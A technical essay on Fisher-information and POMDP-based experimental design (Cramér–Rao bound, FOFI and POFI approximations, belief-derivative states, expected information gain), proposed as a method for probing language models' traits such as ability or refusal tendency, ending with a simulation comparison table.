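# Fisher-Information Experiment Design for Probing AI Models

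## Fisher information, hidden states and the question

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose an experiment so that its results determine an unknown quantity as precisely as possible. A common measure of this precision is Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the 2010s, a few statisticians combined it with dynamic programming, a technique for planning a sequence of decisions, to choose inputs for systems whose internal state an experimenter can only partly observe, such as a nerve cell with an electrode attached. Someone testing a large language model seems to be in a similar position. The tester sends prompts, reads answers, sometimes records or alters the numbers inside the network, and wants to learn a property that no single answer reveals. Whether the statisticians' method would work for language models is an open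 question, and much of the answer depends on definitions.

### Likelihood, score and information

Suppose the probability of some data y depends on a fixed unknown quantity θ, the parameter. Write that probability p(y|θ). With y fixed at what the experimenter saw and θ free to vary, the same expression is the likelihood, which ranks candidate values of θ by how probable each would have made the data. The score is the derivative of its logarithm:

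s(y; θ) = ∂/∂θ log p(y|θ)

At the true θ the score averages to zero over repeated experiments. Its square does not, and the Fisher information is the average of that square:

I(θ) = E[s(y; θ)²]

When I(θ) is large, a small change in θ makes the data noticeably more or less probable, so an experimenter can tell neighbouring values apart. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), which concerns the choice of instrument settings, treats Fisher information as a measure of local distinguishability. The measure is local because a derivative compares θ only with its immediate neighbours. Fisher information adds across independent observations, so n independent repeats carry n times the information of one.

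The Cramér–Rao bound shows how Fisher information limits precision. An unbiased estimator, one whose average over repeated experiments equals θ, has a variance of at least 1/I(θ). *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) credits the inequality to Rao (1945), Darmois (1945) and Cramér (1946), who found it independently. The bound follows because the covariance between the score and an unbiased estimator is 1, and a squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances. If the estimator has bias b(θ), this covariance becomes 1 + b′(θ), and the bound becomes (1 + b′(θ))²/I(θ).

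*Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to optical quantum metrology, lists two conditions for the bound: the score must be well behaved for every outcome, and differentiating in θ must commute with averaging over outcomes. A uniform distribution between 0 and θ violates them because the range of possible outcomes changes with θ. *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (2025) notes that yes/no observations do not have this problem. It also cites a 1947 extension by Wolfowitz to experiments where the decision to stop depends on the data collected so far. The extension replaces the fixed number of observations with the average number and requires different regularity conditions.

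An estimator may not reach the floor on the variance. In *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, de Lima (2025) proves that, under further regularity assumptions, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate (the θ with the highest likelihood) approaches the floor as the sample grows. In small samples, it may stay above the floor. Biased estimators can also have a smaller total error than any unbiased one. De Lima's example is the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks three or more estimated means towards a common point and has a smaller expected squared error than the sample means, whatever the true values are.

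### A yes/no response

Many tests of language models end in a yes or a no: correct or incorrect, refused or answered. Let p be the probability of a yes. A yes then has score 1/p and a no has score −1/(1−p). Averaging the squares gives

I(p) = p · 1/p² + (1−p) · 1/(1−p)² = 1/(p(1−p))

per trial. At p = 0.5 that is 4, so 100 independent trials carry 400, and the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is at least 1/√400 = 0.05. At p = 0.9 the 100 trials carry about 1,111 and the floor is 0.03. The observed fraction of yeses attains the floor exactly, as de Lima shows.

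Information about p is thus lowest at 0.5, but choosing prompts with near-certain outcomes is usually a mistake, because the tester seldom cares about p for one prompt. The tester more often wants a parameter θ that governs p across many prompts, and the information about θ is (dp/dθ)²/(p(1−p)). In a constructed example, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). Then dp/dθ = p(1−p), so the information about θ is p(1−p), which peaks at p = 0.5. A hundred questions that the model gets right half the time give a standard error of 0.2 on θ. A hundred that it gets right 90% of the time give a standard error of 0.33, and a tester would need about 278 of them to reach 0.2.

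### Choosing inputs to maximise information

The tester in that example cannot change θ but can choose b, and choosing it well is a small optimal design problem. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, describe every such problem as having two ingredients, an experiment and a mathematical model that simulates candidate experiments before any data exist. Except in special cases, such as linear models with normally distributed noise, the information depends on θ, the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. In this example, the best difficulty b equals the unknown ability. Experimenters deal with this by starting from a rough guess or by averaging over a prior distribution for θ. Expected information gain, a related measure that already includes the prior, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ, measured by entropy.

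With several parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix in which each entry is the average product of the scores for a pair of parameters. To rank designs, the experimenter has to reduce this matrix to one number. D-optimal designs maximise the matrix's determinant, which minimises the volume of the confidence region. A-optimal designs minimise the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of its inverse, which minimises the average variance of the estimates. E-optimal designs minimise the variance in the worst-estimated direction, and c-optimal designs minimise the variance of one chosen combination of parameters.

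Maximising the trace of the matrix itself is easier, but Huan and colleagues point out that it is not equivalent to A-optimality. In a constructed example, one design provides information of 1,000 about θ₁ and 0.1 about θ₂, while another provides 9 about each, with no cross terms in either. The first design has the higher trace (1,000.1 against 18) and determinant (100 against 81), but its variance for θ₂ is at least 10, while the second achieves 0.11 for both parameters. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (2026) similarly warns that shrinking one dimension of uncertainty can greatly improve the determinant while others stay wide.

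In the extreme case, the data carry no information about one direction in parameter space, and the matrix is singular. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task depends only on the sum of its ability θ₁ and its readiness to comply θ₂. Each trial then contributes a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). More trials sharpen the estimate of the sum but not of the difference, because raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves every likelihood unchanged. The trace can be large, but the determinant is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Adding an input whose outcome depends on θ₁ alone solves this. It adds a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which makes the determinant positive and both parameters estimable.

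The information matrix is a local measure, so it can be singular at one parameter value even when the parameter is identifiable, meaning that different values of it give different distributions of data. For example, a normal observation with mean θ³ and variance 1 has information 9θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0. Enough data will still locate θ there, but much more slowly than where the information is positive. If the mean is θ² instead, the information is positive everywhere except zero, but no amount of data can distinguish θ from −θ.

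### States that change during the experiment

A Markov decision process describes a system that changes between trials, unlike the system considered so far. The process has a set of states, a set of inputs, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and input. Dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards from the last step.

A hypothetical device has two modes, active and quiet. Asking it a question earns 4 points in active mode and 1 in quiet mode, and doesn't change the mode. A "switch" input earns nothing, but it moves a quiet device to active with probability 0.9 and leaves an active device active. On the last step, asking is always best. If the device is quiet with two steps left, asking twice earns 2 points, while switching and then asking earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 on average. Switching first is therefore better,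 but one-step selection would result in asking first because it considers only the immediate points.

If the experimenter cannot see the mode, the problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) presents POMDPs as an extension of Markov decision processes to uncertain sensing. The experimenter plans with a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. Say an active device answers yes with probability 0.8 and a quiet one with probability 0.2. Starting from even odds, a yes raises the belief in "active" to 0.8 and a no lowers it to 0.2. With two steps left, switching is better than asking if that belief is below about 0.30, so the best plan is to switch after a no and keep asking after a yes.

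The mode is a hidden state, written x. The rate, 0.8, would be a parameter if the experimenter did not know it. Because the rate is fixed, every answer from an active device is evidence about it, however old the answer is. Evidence about the mode can become outdated. If the device also flips by itself with probability 0.1 per step, a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.74 by the next step without a new observation. An experimenter who mistakes a changing state for a parameter averages over different conditions and reports a standard error that is too small. One who mistakes a parameter for a changing state discards good data. Real problems often contain both hidden states and unknown parameters. Kumar and Ghate, in *Information Directed Policy Sampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Parametric Uncertainty*, formulate POMDPs whose transition and measurement probabilities have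 unknown parameters.

### From nerve cells to language models

The idea of steering a changing system towards informative states comes from *Control Theory and Experimental Design in Diffusion Processes* (Hooker, Lin and Rogers, 2012 preprint; published in the *SIAM/ASA Journal on Uncertainty Quantification*, 2015). In the paper's main example, an experimenter injects current into a neuron and measures its voltage. The state is the voltage and the fraction of ion channels that are open, and the parameter might be the conductance of the calcium channels. Typical experiments inject a step, a pulse or a sine wave. Hooker and colleagues instead set the current from moment to moment, using the voltages recorded so far, because some states carry far more information about the parameter than others. They computed the best input as if the whole state could be observed, then substituted an estimate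 of the state.

*Experimental Design for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Thorbergsson and Hooker, 2018; preprint 2012) calls the quantity behind that plan the full-observation Fisher information (FOFI). This is the information the experiment would yield if the experimenter could see the state, and the data actually collected may carry much less. The paper's alternative, partial-observation Fisher information (POFI), approximates the information in the actual observations by using only the last few. Both papers design experiments to estimate one parameter at a time. Thorbergsson and Hooker say that extending the method to several parameters would be straightforward with the trace of the information matrix but harder with the determinant.

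Neither paper is about language models, and nobody appears to have run their dynamic programme on one, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from the definitions. "Activations" are the numbers a network computes between input and output, and an "intervention" is a deliberate change to them. A "readout" is a function, often a trained linear classifier, that turns activations into an estimate.

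| | Neuron experiment | Language model, prompts only | Language model, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter θ | Calcium conductance | A fixed trait, such as ability in a subject or tendency to refuse | The same, or the strength of an internal mechanism |
| Hidden state x | Voltage and open channels | Unseen instructions or memory; how the model has classed the conversation | Whatever the recorded activations leave out |
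| Test input u | Injected current | A prompt or the next turn | A prompt or an intervention |
| Observation y | Noisy voltage | Text, sometimes word probabilities | Text, activations or a readout |
| Response law | Biophysical equations | A fitted statistical curve | The network's own computation, plus a fitted link to θ |

The state row obscures a difference between neurons and language models. A tester who holds a model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the full text of a conversation can compute the probability of every possible next word, so nothing about the system is hidden in the way a neuron's channels are. The tester still lacks θ, which summarises the model's behaviour over inputs that nobody has tried. Hidden states do arise when a provider adds instructions the tester cannot see, or when the tester describes the network coarsely, for instance by whether it has registered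 that an input comes from an evaluation (test recognition, known in the literature as evaluation awareness).

The mathematical assumptions also need to be rechecked. Thorbergsson and Hooker require every observation to have positive probability from every state under every input, and the probabilities to vary smoothly with θ. A model that samples each word at random from its full distribution can meet the first requirement, but a model that always outputs the most likely word does not.

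### What "reduces to a POMDP" could mean

A claim that testing a language model "reduces to a POMDP" might only be about notation, meaning that the problem has states, inputs, observations and something to maximise, so the same mathematics describes it. Such claims are common for sequential experiments and often correct. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, formulate sequential design as a POMDP with information-theoretic rewards, and Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that the search for a design policy reduces to solving a Markov decision process. Fisher information fits this framework less well because the information in an observation depends on the history before it, whereas each mode in the constructed device above had a fixed reward. Hooker's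 talk abstract, *Optimal Adaptive Design of Experiments for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, calls the partially observed case "a non-standard control problem".

The claim might instead be that a usable algorithm exists. This is a much stronger claim, because an exact plan needs a decision for every possible history of inputs and observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the experiment. Thorbergsson and Hooker shortened the history to make the computation feasible, but they still restrict their numerical method to systems with low-dimensional states, whereas a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions for each word.

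The claim might instead be that the assumptions hold, so that the computed information predicts the precision a tester will get. Hooker and colleagues take the form of their equations as known, "usually from first principles", with only the value of θ missing. No comparable equations exist for when a chatbot refuses a request. If the assumed response law is wrong (misspecification), the formula still returns a number and the algorithm still maximises it, perhaps by choosing the prompts where the assumed curve fits worst. The parameter may also change during the test. If a provider replaces the served model halfway through 100 trials, the tester can still report a pass rate of 50% with a standard error of 0.05, but that pass rate may not describe either version.

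## What kind of decision problem Fisher information creates

We assume for now that the response law is correct and that θ stays fixed during the experiment. Dynamic programming needs a reward that adds up step by step and a state that summarises everything relevant about the past. Fisher information easily provides the reward. The state is harder to define. In an ordinary POMDP the belief is a sufficient summary, but here it leaves out something that affects how informative the next observation will be.

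### Information as a sum over steps

At step t the experimenter knows the history h_t: the observations y₀ to y_t and the inputs u₀ to u_{t−1}. They choose an input u_t, the hidden state changes, and a new observation y_{t+1} arrives. After T steps, the probability of the whole record is a product with two factors per step: the probability that the experimenter's rule selects u_t given h_t, and the probability of y_{t+1} given h_t and u_t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

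The rule can be random and can use everything in the history, but it cannot use the true value of θ, which the experimenter does not know. Its factors therefore do not vary with θ, and their derivatives are zero. What remains is

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T, where s_{t+1} = ∂/∂θ log p(y_{t+1} | h_t, u_t, θ)

so adaptive choice of inputs adds no term to the score. A rule that relies on a running estimate of θ changes nothing here, since the estimate is a function of the history. The argument would fail if someone with outside knowledge of θ chose the inputs, such as an employee of the company that trained the model, because the choices themselves would then be evidence.

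Squaring S produces the squares of the individual scores and the products of scores from different steps. Given the history and the input, s_{t+1} averages to zero, as any score does at the true θ. Every earlier score is already a known number by then, so its product with s_{t+1} also averages to zero. Only the squares survive:

I(θ) = E[s₁²] + E[s₂²] + … + E[s_T²]

The observations depend on one another, but their Fisher information is still additive if each score is conditional on past observations. Thorbergsson and Hooker prove this by induction.

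Adaptive choice changes the total through the averages, because it determines which histories occur and which inputs follow them. Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, place the best adaptive rule's average performance between two benchmarks. The lower is the best fixed schedule, which is a special case of an adaptive rule, and the upper is the best schedule chosen with knowledge of the unknown quantity. Some methods can at best match the lower benchmark because they use fixed schedules. *Particle-based Gaussian process optimization for input design in nonlinear dynamical models* (2016), for example, describes a method for systems with hidden states that chooses the whole input sequence in advance.

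### Fisher Information to Go

With the total written as a sum, the backward recursion follows. Let F_t(h_t) be the most information that the experimenter can expect from the remaining steps. Then F_T = 0, and

F_t(h_t) = max over u of E[ s_{t+1}² + F_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) | h_t, u ]

Thorbergsson and Hooker call F_t the "Fisher Information to Go". It has the usual form of a dynamic programme, except that the reward s_{t+1}² depends on the whole history.

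The history can matter a great deal, as in the constructed device with an active and a quiet mode. Suppose the active mode's rate of yeses, 0.8, is now the unknown θ, the quiet mode's rate of 0.2 is still known, and the two modes start at even odds. The expected information about θ from the first question is 1. If the first two answers are yes and then no, the belief returns to even odds, but the expected information from the third question is only 0.016.

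The answer to the third question reveals almost nothing about θ because two effects nearly cancel. If θ were slightly higher, an active device would answer yes more often. But a yes followed by a no would also be less typical of an active device, so the device would be less likely to be active. The probability of a yes to the third question therefore hardly changes with θ. An experimenter who tracked only the belief would treat the first and third questions as equally useful.

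Keeping the whole history avoids the mistake but is rarely computationally feasible. With L possible observations and l possible inputs over T steps, the first backward step alone covers L^T · l^(T−1) histories. For two observations, two inputs and 20 steps, that is about 550 billion.

### Planning as if the hidden state were visible

Hooker and colleagues avoid the problem by planning with FOFI. If the experimenter could see the state, the score at each step would be the derivative of log p(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_t, θ), and its expected square, the reward for that step, would depend only on the present state and input. For a diffusion, the continuous random process they use for the neuron, the reward is the squared sensitivity of the system's average drift to θ, divided by the noise variance. Informative states are therefore those where a small change in θ would visibly change where the system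 goes next.

This reward can grow without limit. In one example from Hooker and colleagues, a quantity decays towards zero at an unknown rate while the input pushes it up or down. The information about the rate grows with the square of the quantity, so the best input is infinite. They restrict the inputs to a finite set and mention a penalty on large inputs as an alternative.

FOFI's reward is a function of the hidden state and the input, so it fits an ordinary POMDP. With K states, solving the version where the state is visible takes about T·K²·l operations. Using that plan when the state is hidden requires estimating the state, which takes about K² more operations per step.

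An identity that Louis published in 1982 gives the gap between FOFI and the information in the data actually collected. Call the score computed from states and observations together the complete-data score. The score of the observations alone is the average of the complete-data score over the hidden states, given the observations. The variance of any quantity equals the variance of its conditional average plus the average of its conditional variance, so

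information in y = information in (x, y) − E[ Var( complete-data score | y ) ]

(The 2012 preprint by Hooker and colleagues prints the variance of the log-likelihood in one line where the identity needs the variance of its derivative. The formula after it is correct.)

If the mode were visible, the first question to the device would give information of 0.5 × 1/(0.8 × 0.2) = 3.125. After a yes, the complete-data score is 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25. After a no, the score is −5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 4. The two answers are equally likely, so the average variance is 2.125. Subtracting this from 3.125 gives the information of 1 given earlier.

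A variance cannot be negative, so FOFI is an upper bound. *Noisy atomic magnetometry with Kalman filtering and measurement-based feedback* (2024) derives a bound of this kind from the more general principle that randomly processing data cannot increase its Fisher information. The bound requires the full data to include everything that θ influences. In the device, θ affects the answers but not the changes of mode, so the state must include the latest answer. If FOFI counted only changes of mode, it would be zero.

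An upper bound can also rank plans wrongly. Suppose two steps remain and the experimenter assigns a probability of 0.6 to the device being active rather than quiet. At each step, the experimenter can ask or use the switch input, which gives no answer. If the mode were visible, the best plan would be to ask an active device twice and to switch a quiet one before asking. Under the FOFI rule, the experimenter treats the device as active, the more likely mode, and so asks first. But asking twice yields 4.13 units of information about θ, while switching and then asking yields 5.30, because the single answer then almost certainly comes from an active device.

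Hooker and colleagues justify their approach for systems where the observations leave little uncertainty about the state. As that uncertainty shrinks, so does the variance term in Louis's identity, and FOFI approaches the correct information. Substituting an estimate for the state is a separate approximation. The separation theorem guarantees that it is optimal for linear systems with a quadratic objective, but not for nonlinear systems in general.

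### An exact reduction

The third question to the device was nearly worthless because of how the belief varied with θ, which suggests adding that variation to the state. Let b(x) be the belief and g(x) = ∂b(x)/∂θ its derivative. At the start, g is zero unless the distribution of the initial state depends on θ. The derivation below uses only Bayes' rule and the product rule.

Fix an input u. For each possible observation y, let M_y(x, x′) be the probability that the system moves from x to x′ and produces y, which is p(x′|x, u, θ) · p(y|x′, θ). First compute the joint probability of y and each new state, along with its derivative:

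w_y(x′) = Σₓ b(x) M_y(x, x′)

ẇ_y(x′) = Σₓ [ g(x) M_y(x, x′) + b(x) ∂M_y(x, x′)/∂θ ]

Summing w_y over the new states gives q_y, the probability of observing y. Summing ẇ_y gives its derivative, q̇_y. The score for this observation is therefore q̇_y/q_y. The new belief and its derivative are

b_y = w_y/q_y and g_y = (ẇ_y − b_y q̇_y)/q_y

The expected reward is the average of the squared score, in which one factor of q_y cancels:

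R(b, g, u) = Σ_y q_y (q̇_y/q_y)² = Σ_y q̇_y²/q_y

Nothing in these formulas refers to the history except through b and g. The pair determines the expected reward of each input, the probability of each observation, and the next pair. The experimenter can compute all of it, so the problem is a fully observed Markov decision process whose state is (b, g):

V_t(b, g) = max over u of { R(b, g, u) + Σ_y q_y V_{t+1}(b_y, g_y) }

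The belief in "active" is 0.5 at both the first and third questions to the device, but its derivative is 0 at the first and −0.94 at the third. These are therefore different states of the enlarged process, which is why the information falls from 1 to 0.016.

The reward is nonlinear but jointly convex in b and g, because q_y and q̇_y are both linear in b and g, the function a²/c is jointly convex for positive c, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The value function is also convex. For any fixed plan, the remaining information is a sum of terms of the same form, one for each possible future record, and taking the maximum over plans preserves convexity.

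The reduction replaces a growing history with a state of fixed size, but that state is continuous. With K hidden states, b and g each have K − 1 free entries, so the device needs two numbers. Thorbergsson and Hooker approximate the neuron by a grid of 625 states, which would need 1,248. The derivative is also unbounded in general. For example, ten yeses and ten noes from the device would bring the belief back to 0.5 with a derivative of −9.4.

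Versions of this construction exist for linear systems with normally distributed noise. The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking the state of such a system, and it updates its estimate after each measurement. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) runs the filter alongside equations for its derivatives and uses both to accumulate the Fisher information matrix. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) compute the information from a joint state of the Kalman estimate and its derivative with respect to θ. They use it to bound how well any algorithm can learn a controller from data collected beforehand, rather than to plan inputs.

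*Information-theoretic multi-time-scale partially observable systems with inspiration from leukemia treatment* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach. It augments a patient's hidden state with the state's sensitivity to θ and a running estimate of θ, which gives a POMDP with a reward based on Fisher information. But it differentiates the state along one particular path, whereas the derivation above differentiates the belief. Its reward is therefore the information in measurements along a known path, which again leaves out the experimenter's uncertainty about the state. The finite-state version with the belief and its derivative appears to be unpublished as a planning method.

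With several parameters, each needs its own derivative of the belief. The trace of the information matrix is still a sum over steps, but the determinant is not. *A note on optimal experiment design for nonlinear systems using dynamic programming* (2015) therefore uses the trace, which avoids adding the accumulated information matrix to the state. However, as described earlier, a design with a large trace can leave one parameter almost unknown. Thorbergsson and Hooker also write down the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse information matrix as an objective for one parameter when the others are nuisances, but they leave its development to future work.

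### Belief-dependent rewards

In POMDP research, problems with nonlinear information rewards are called ρ-POMDPs. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, defines a ρ-POMDP as a POMDP whose reward is an arbitrary function ρ(b, u) of the belief and the input. An ordinary POMDP is the special case where ρ(b, u) = Σₓ b(x) r(x, u), which is linear in the belief. FOFI belongs to this special case, but a reward for being certain does not, because certainty is a property of the whole distribution. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, give the example of an agent that monitors a museum and earns a reward whenever its belief about a visitor's location puts more than a set probability on one place.

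Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* that many standard approximation methods do not apply to such rewards because the methods rely on linearity. Some specialised solvers handle rewards that are convex in the belief, and others handle Lipschitz-continuous rewards, whose rate of change has a fixed limit. Molloy extends the theory behind the Lipschitz solvers to every discount factor below 1; earlier results for experiments of unlimited length required a factor below 0.5. Thomas and colleagues use a tree search that samples possible futures and requires neither convexity nor Lipschitz continuity, although their proof of convergence assumes that the reward is continuous.

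The Fisher reward depends on g as well as b, so it is not a ρ-POMDP reward on the original hidden states, and the solvers don't apply unchanged. Convexity makes it plausible to adapt the first group, since those solvers approximate a convex value function from below with flat pieces. A tree search could carry the derivative along each simulated path. Either adaptation would be new work, and the unbounded derivative would need careful handling.

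### Keeping only recent observations

Thorbergsson and Hooker's POFI conditions each score on the last m + 1 observations and inputs and assumes a fixed distribution for the hidden state at the start of that window. The resulting policy is a lookup table that maps recent observations and inputs to the next input, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate the state while the experiment runs.

The approximation works if the influence of past states fades. The mixing assumption states this condition precisely. For any input and observation, the probability of producing that observation while moving into a given set of states must lie between two fixed positive multiples of the probability that a common distribution assigns to that set. The distribution and the multiples must be the same for every starting state. Each step then reduces the influence of the earlier state by at least a constant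 factor. The closer the two multiples are, the faster that influence fades, and the theorems express this with a number ρ below 1 (unrelated to the ρ in ρ-POMDP).

Theorem 1 states that, for any policy and any m < T,

|FI − POFI_m| ≤ c₁ (T − 1 − m) ρ^(m/2)

where FI is the correct Fisher information of the observations. The error can have either sign, so POFI is not a bound in the way FOFI is. Theorem 2 concerns the policy that an experimenter obtains by maximising POFI. Compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, it loses at most

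c₂ T(T + 1) ρ^(m/2)

Neither constant depends on the window length m or the experiment length T. In both theorems, the bound on the loss shrinks exponentially as m grows. The second theorem's bound also grows with the square of T, while the total information usually grows in proportion to T. To keep that bound below a fixed share of the total information, m therefore has to grow, but only with the logarithm of T.

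These guarantees are of little use for small windows. If asking never changes the device's mode, the mixing assumption fails, because an active device can never become quiet and no common distribution fits both starting points. If the device also flips by itself with probability 0.1 per step, the assumption holds with ρ = 8/9, and the bound shrinks tenfold for every 39 or so extra observations in the window. For this constructed device, with even odds at the start, the published formula gives c₁ ≈ 260,000. FOFI already limits the average information to 6.25 per question, and the error bound per step falls below that only when m exceeds 180.

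Thorbergsson and Hooker mostly use m = 1. They support such short windows with simulations, since the theorems show only that the approximation becomes correct in the limit. The influence of earlier steps may fade even more slowly in conversations with a language model than in the flipping device.

The computation needed for planning also sets an upper limit on the window. The appendix gives it as T·L^(m+2)·l^(m+1) operations, while the main text has one fewer power of L. By the appendix's formula, the device with two answers, two inputs, 20 steps and m = 1 needs 640 operations in total. For a tester who sorts a model's replies into 50 categories and chooses among 100 prompts, each step takes 1.25 billion operations with m = 1 and about 6 trillion with m = 2. Exact planning on beliefs has a similar limit, which Keshvari and colleagues put at roughly a million combinations of inputs on a single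 processor thread. With 100 prompts, a tester would reach that after three steps.

### Designing for an unknown parameter

The best design depends on the unknown θ in more ways here than noted earlier, because θ affects the reward, the probabilities of future observations and the tracking of the hidden state. The experimenter therefore has to guess θ to plan an experiment that estimates it. *ASID* (2024), which trains robots to explore objects in ways that maximise Fisher information, has the same circularity. A wrong guess makes the experiment less informative than it could have been, but it doesn't invalidate the data, because the likelihood remains correct however the experimenter chose the inputs.

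Both neuron papers handle this by averaging the information over a prior distribution for θ. The experimenter lists some candidate values, gives each a weight, and uses the dynamic programme to maximise the weighted average. This need not minimise expected squared error, although Hooker and colleagues describe it as corresponding to a quadratic loss. Expected squared error follows the average of the variance floor, 1/I(θ), which can favour a different design. Suppose θ has two equally likely values. One design gives information of 100 at the first value and 1 at the second, while another gives 30 at both. The first has the higher average information (50.5 against 30), but its average variance floor is 0.505, against 0.033 for the second. Averaging log I(θ) also favours the second design. But the simple recursion no longer applies to either alternative, because neither the logarithm nor the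 reciprocal of the total information is a sum over steps.

A second weakness is that a plan made in advance keeps using the same weights even after the answers have ruled out some candidates. In principle, the enlarged state can include the current weights and a separate belief and derivative for each candidate, but for a two-mode device with ten candidate values, that would take 29 numbers, which is already too many for a fine grid.

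Thorbergsson and Hooker instead recompute the policy during the experiment. After each observation, they update the weights by Bayes' rule and solve a version of the problem with no fixed end, in which later information counts slightly less. They start each calculation from the previous solution, which saves time because the weights usually change little between steps. For systems that change too fast for this, Hooker and colleagues suggest preparing one policy per candidate value and using the one that matches the current estimate.

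Recomputing the plan still doesn't account for future learning, because each new plan treats the current weights as fixed. It therefore assigns no value to an input for helping to choose later inputs. Hooker and colleagues state that their dynamic programme accounts for how an input affects the system's future, but not for how it affects later choices by improving the estimate of θ.

### Expected information gain as the reward

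A Bayesian experimenter can plan for both by treating θ as an unchanging part of the hidden state. The belief then covers x and θ jointly, and the reward is the reduction in the entropy of θ. This is a ρ-POMDP in the strict sense, because the entropy can be computed from the belief alone, without derivatives. The reductions at successive steps add up to the total reduction, so the recursion has the same form as before.

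*Nesting Particle Filters for Experimental Design in Dynamical Systems* (Iqbal, Corenflos and colleagues, 2024) derives such a sum for systems whose state is visible. The reward at each step compares how well the updated distribution of θ explains the new outcome with how probable the previous distribution made that outcome. The reward depends on the whole history, as the Fisher reward does, but only through what the history implies about θ.

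The two objectives agree closely when the prior for θ is narrow. If the prior has variance v, the expected information gain is then approximately ½·v·I(θ) in natural-logarithm units, so the same experiment maximises both. When the data are plentiful and the posterior is close to normal, expected information gain instead ranks designs by the average of ½ log I(θ), which favours the second design in the example above.

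With a broad prior and little data, the two objectives can rank experiments in opposite orders. Suppose θ is the time on a twelve-hour clock and the experimenter can read only one hand. The minute hand gives the minutes past the hour with a standard error of 1 minute, and the hour hand gives the time with a standard error of 10 minutes. The minute hand has 100 times the Fisher information, but if every time is equally likely beforehand, the expected information gain is about 3.9 bits for the minute hand and 4.1 bits for the hour hand. After reading the minute hand, the experimenter still has twelve candidate times, and the Cramér–Rao floor of 1 minute does not account for the error from picking the wrong one. If the experimenter already knows the hour, the minute hand is the better choice under both objectives.

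The choice between expected information gain and Fisher information depends on what the tester already knows and what kind of error matters. Expected information gain suits a tester who must first separate very different explanations of a model's behaviour. It also ranks experiments the same way whether the parameter is a rate or the logarithm of that rate, whereas the ranking from Fisher information averaged over a prior can change. For a tester who cares about squared error, Keshvari and colleagues recommend using the expected posterior variance, because it equals the average squared error exactly.

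The Bayesian formulation has its own computational burden. The combined hidden state includes θ, which never changes, so the mixing assumption behind POFI fails. An early answer can remain as informative about θ as a recent one, so the planner has to keep a distribution over θ instead of a short window of answers. *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2025) does this with weighted samples of the state and parameter together, and its computation grows only linearly with the length of the experiment.

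*Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) writes out the full Bellman recursion for a reward of this kind but calls exact dynamic programming "generally impractical". It instead plans a short fixed sequence of inputs, applies only the first, updates the distribution of θ and plans again. This method can account for an input moving the system to a more informative state, but within each plan, later inputs cannot depend on earlier answers.

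## Simulated systems with a known answer

The effect of these approximations depends on the system, and simulation is the simplest way to measure it. A researcher chooses the true θ, generates data under several input policies and compares the estimates with the truth. The researcher repeats this to estimate the bias (average error) and standard deviation of each policy's estimates. With N runs, the measured standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2N) if the estimates are roughly normal, which is 4.4% for 256 runs and 3.2% for 500. The ratio of two policies' standard deviations has a larger relative error, about 1/√N if the runs are independent. Some published differences between policies are smaller than that error.

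### A chain whose most informative state is invisible

Thorbergsson and Hooker built a small system in which FOFI and POFI lead to very different inputs. The system has a hidden state, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and a visible signal, which can be 1 or 2. The unknown parameter p, between 0 and 0.5, affects two probabilities. The hidden state moves from 1 to 2 with probability p/2, and the signal flips with probability p/2 when the hidden state is 3. When the hidden state is 1 or 2, the signal flips half the time, regardless of p. At each step, the experimenter picks an input that encourages the hidden state either to stay at 1 or 3, or to leave those values.

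If the hidden state were visible, state 1 would be the best place to collect data. With p = 0.37, the true value in the simulation, the published probabilities imply that a step from state 1 yields an information of at least 2.1, and a step from state 3 at most 1.2. The FOFI policy therefore holds the system in state 1 and pushes it out of state 3. But the experimenter sees only the signal, which behaves identically in states 1 and 2, so moves between them are almost undetectable. Most of the usable evidence comes from state 3. Even with a visible state, the FOFI policy would put the system in state 3 on only 20% of steps, compared with 41% under random inputs.

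The POFI policy with m = 1 encourages the system to stay if the signal has just kept its value and to leave if it has just flipped. Flips are rare in state 3, so an unchanged signal suggests that the system is there. The table gives the results of 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. Its last column relies on variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

| Policy | Standard deviation of the estimate of p | Steps needed to match POFI (m = 1) |
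|---|---|---|
| FOFI | 0.0798 | 2,900 |
| Random inputs | 0.0621 | 1,750 |
| POFI, m = 0 | 0.0591 | 1,590 |
| POFI, m = 1 | 0.0469 | 1,000 |
| POFI, m = 2 | 0.0467 | 990 |

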